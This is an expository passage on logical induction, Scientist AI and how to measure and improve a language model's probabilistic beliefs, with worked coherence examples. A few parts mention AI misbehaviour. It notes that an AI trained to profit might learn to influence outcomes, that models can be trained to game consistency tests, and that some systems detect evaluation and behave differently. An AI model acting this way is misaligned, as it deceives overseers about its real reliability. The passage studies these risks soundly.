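- **The full version is far too slow.** A short list of traders is practical, but it protects only against those traders.
- **The guarantee covers the prices, not the AI.** An AI agent that makes plans using its own beliefs can go on making the mistakes that the market corrects.

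This approach can also conflict with the one Bengio and colleagues propose. They don't want training to reward a network for what happens after people use its answers. A trader gains influence when its bets pay off. If a designer also trained the AI to make money in the market, the AI might learn to influence the outcomes. It might affect which theorems get published first, or whether a prediction about people comes true, though it can't change whether 1,000,003 is prime.

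### Which numbers count as beliefs

A market's beliefs are its prices, but a language model's beliefs could be measured in several ways. The model might write "70%" when asked for a probability, give "yes" a 90% chance of being its next word, and answer "yes" in 20 chats out of 20, so a tester would get a different record from each measure.

None of these has to match the beliefs that guide the model's actions. Levine describes a way to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, based on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Suppose an agent must choose between treatments A and B, each of which works only on a different type of patient. It can't see a patient's type, but we tell it how common each type is and vary the proportions. If it switches to A once 40% of patients are the type that A can help, it must consider A one and a half times as effective on those patients as B is on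 the others.

Richens and Everitt show that using this method repeatedly reveals an approximate model of everything that bears on the agent's goal. The tester must know the goal, because many combinations of goals and beliefs lead to the same behaviour. The agent must also choose almost optimally under a wide range of changes, so the method is least useful for an agent whose beliefs are badly wrong.

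Bengio and colleagues try to make Scientist AI's beliefs visible by having the system express its reasoning as explicit statements. The network gives each statement a probability, and these probabilities affect the final answer. The researchers acknowledge that the network could still have beliefs it can't express in words.

### Ordinary questions and their answers

The standards in earlier sections apply to sentences that are exactly true or false, unlike "Hello!" or "red is the best colour". Bengio and colleagues turn such remarks into statements about who said or prefers what. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" counts as a valid statement, but people could disagree about whether a few drops at the airport would make it true. If a model gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another, its probabilities may be inconsistent, or it may have interpreted the two wordings differently.

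Even in mathematics, the translation into a formal statement can go wrong. Levine imagines a tool that proves inequalities and returns a valid formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A proof checker can't detect this mistake because it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement.

Something also has to supply the theorems that settle the bets. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, and a finished run can do it for computer programs. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the sentences being bet on could also describe the bits of a webcam image, so that one market would learn about both logic and the world.

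News reports and most other sources can be wrong, but a deductive process never withdraws a sentence. If it publishes a contradiction, every market meets the criterion. Scientist AI's rule for training data would help, because "The newspaper reported on May 3 that the bridge had closed" stays true even if the report was wrong. But a process that publishes only such sentences never settles whether the bridge closed, so no trader can collect on a bet about it.

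### Training on the test

A developer who knows how a test works can train a model to pass it. If the test only checks that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%, the model can learn to assign 50% to any claim that looks unfamiliar. Keeping some questions secret may not be enough. Levine's imaginary tool does well on secret problems because those problems use the same standard forms and substitutions as its training data.

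Mathematics has an advantage for such tests because a tester can produce endless new questions whose answers the tester knows but the model can't easily work out. For example, the tester can multiply two large random primes and ask for the last digit of the smaller one. A model that can't factor the product should assign a probability of about 25% to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. A model that learns this from practice questions has learned the right pattern, but its score is then poor evidence of how it handles other kinds of question.

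Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Such a system might give more careful probabilities during a test than in ordinary use.

### Whether it helps to get closer to an ideal

Garrabrant and colleagues defend their ideal by analogy with Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor. The analogy works well for the general idea of combining many simple strategies, but less well for guarantees. Solomonoff's predictor never does worse than an expert on its list by more than a fixed amount, however long the sequence, and this guarantee still holds with a list of 1,000 experts. A shortened version of LIA also limits each trader's winnings, but its mistakes about a claim can last until someone settles the claim.

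They also mention variational methods, which approximate Bayesian inference. As Levine explains, these choose from a limited family of beliefs by minimising a quantity equal to

distance from the exact Bayesian answer + a constant.

The constant is the same for every belief in the family, so a program can get closer to the exact answer without knowing that answer. Logical induction has nothing comparable, because any finite record of prices is the start of some logical inductor's record. No finite record is therefore closer to the criterion than any other.

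Getting closer to an ideal may not help, even where we can measure the distance. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse. This is the problem of second best, and it applies to beliefs too. For example, a reasoner could spend so long making its probabilities coherent that it has no time left to test whether 1,000,003 is prime.

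Suppose a reasoner gives 60% to both A and "not A". It can become coherent in several ways, which we can compare using the squared penalty from earlier:

| Probabilities of A and "not A" | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Changing to 60% and 40% makes the reasoner coherent, but less accurate if A is false. Changing to 50% and 50% improves its total score whether or not A is true.

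Julia Staffel builds on cases like this in her reply to the problem of second best, arguing that getting closer to coherence is worthwhile if the reasoner does it in the right way. She and Glauber De Bona showed that some ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy. With the squared penalty, moving straight towards the nearest coherent probabilities does so, even if the reasoner goes only part of the way. At 55% and 55%, for example, the penalty is 0.505 whether or not A is true.

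The reasoner can benefit without being logically omniscient. Moving towards the nearest probabilities that respect the logical relations it has noticed improves its total accuracy across the related claims, because the truth respects those relations too. But individual answers can get worse. If A is true, moving from 60% to 50% gives a worse answer to someone who asked only about A. This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues' repairs made GPT-4o-mini's answers more consistent without reliably improving its forecasts.

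Staffel's reply works for coherence because we can measure how far a set of probabilities is from being coherent. To apply it to logical induction, someone would first have to choose a finite measure, such as how much a fixed list of traders can win by a certain day, and then show that reducing it makes the reasoner more accurate. With the market maker that Paleka and colleagues used, a trader who moves a price earns exactly the amount by which the new price beats the old one on a logarithmic score, which is a measure of accuracy. A trader could make 9.5 cents from answers of 70% and 40% to the same question, so changing both answers to 55.5% improves their total score by the same amount, whether the claim is true or false.
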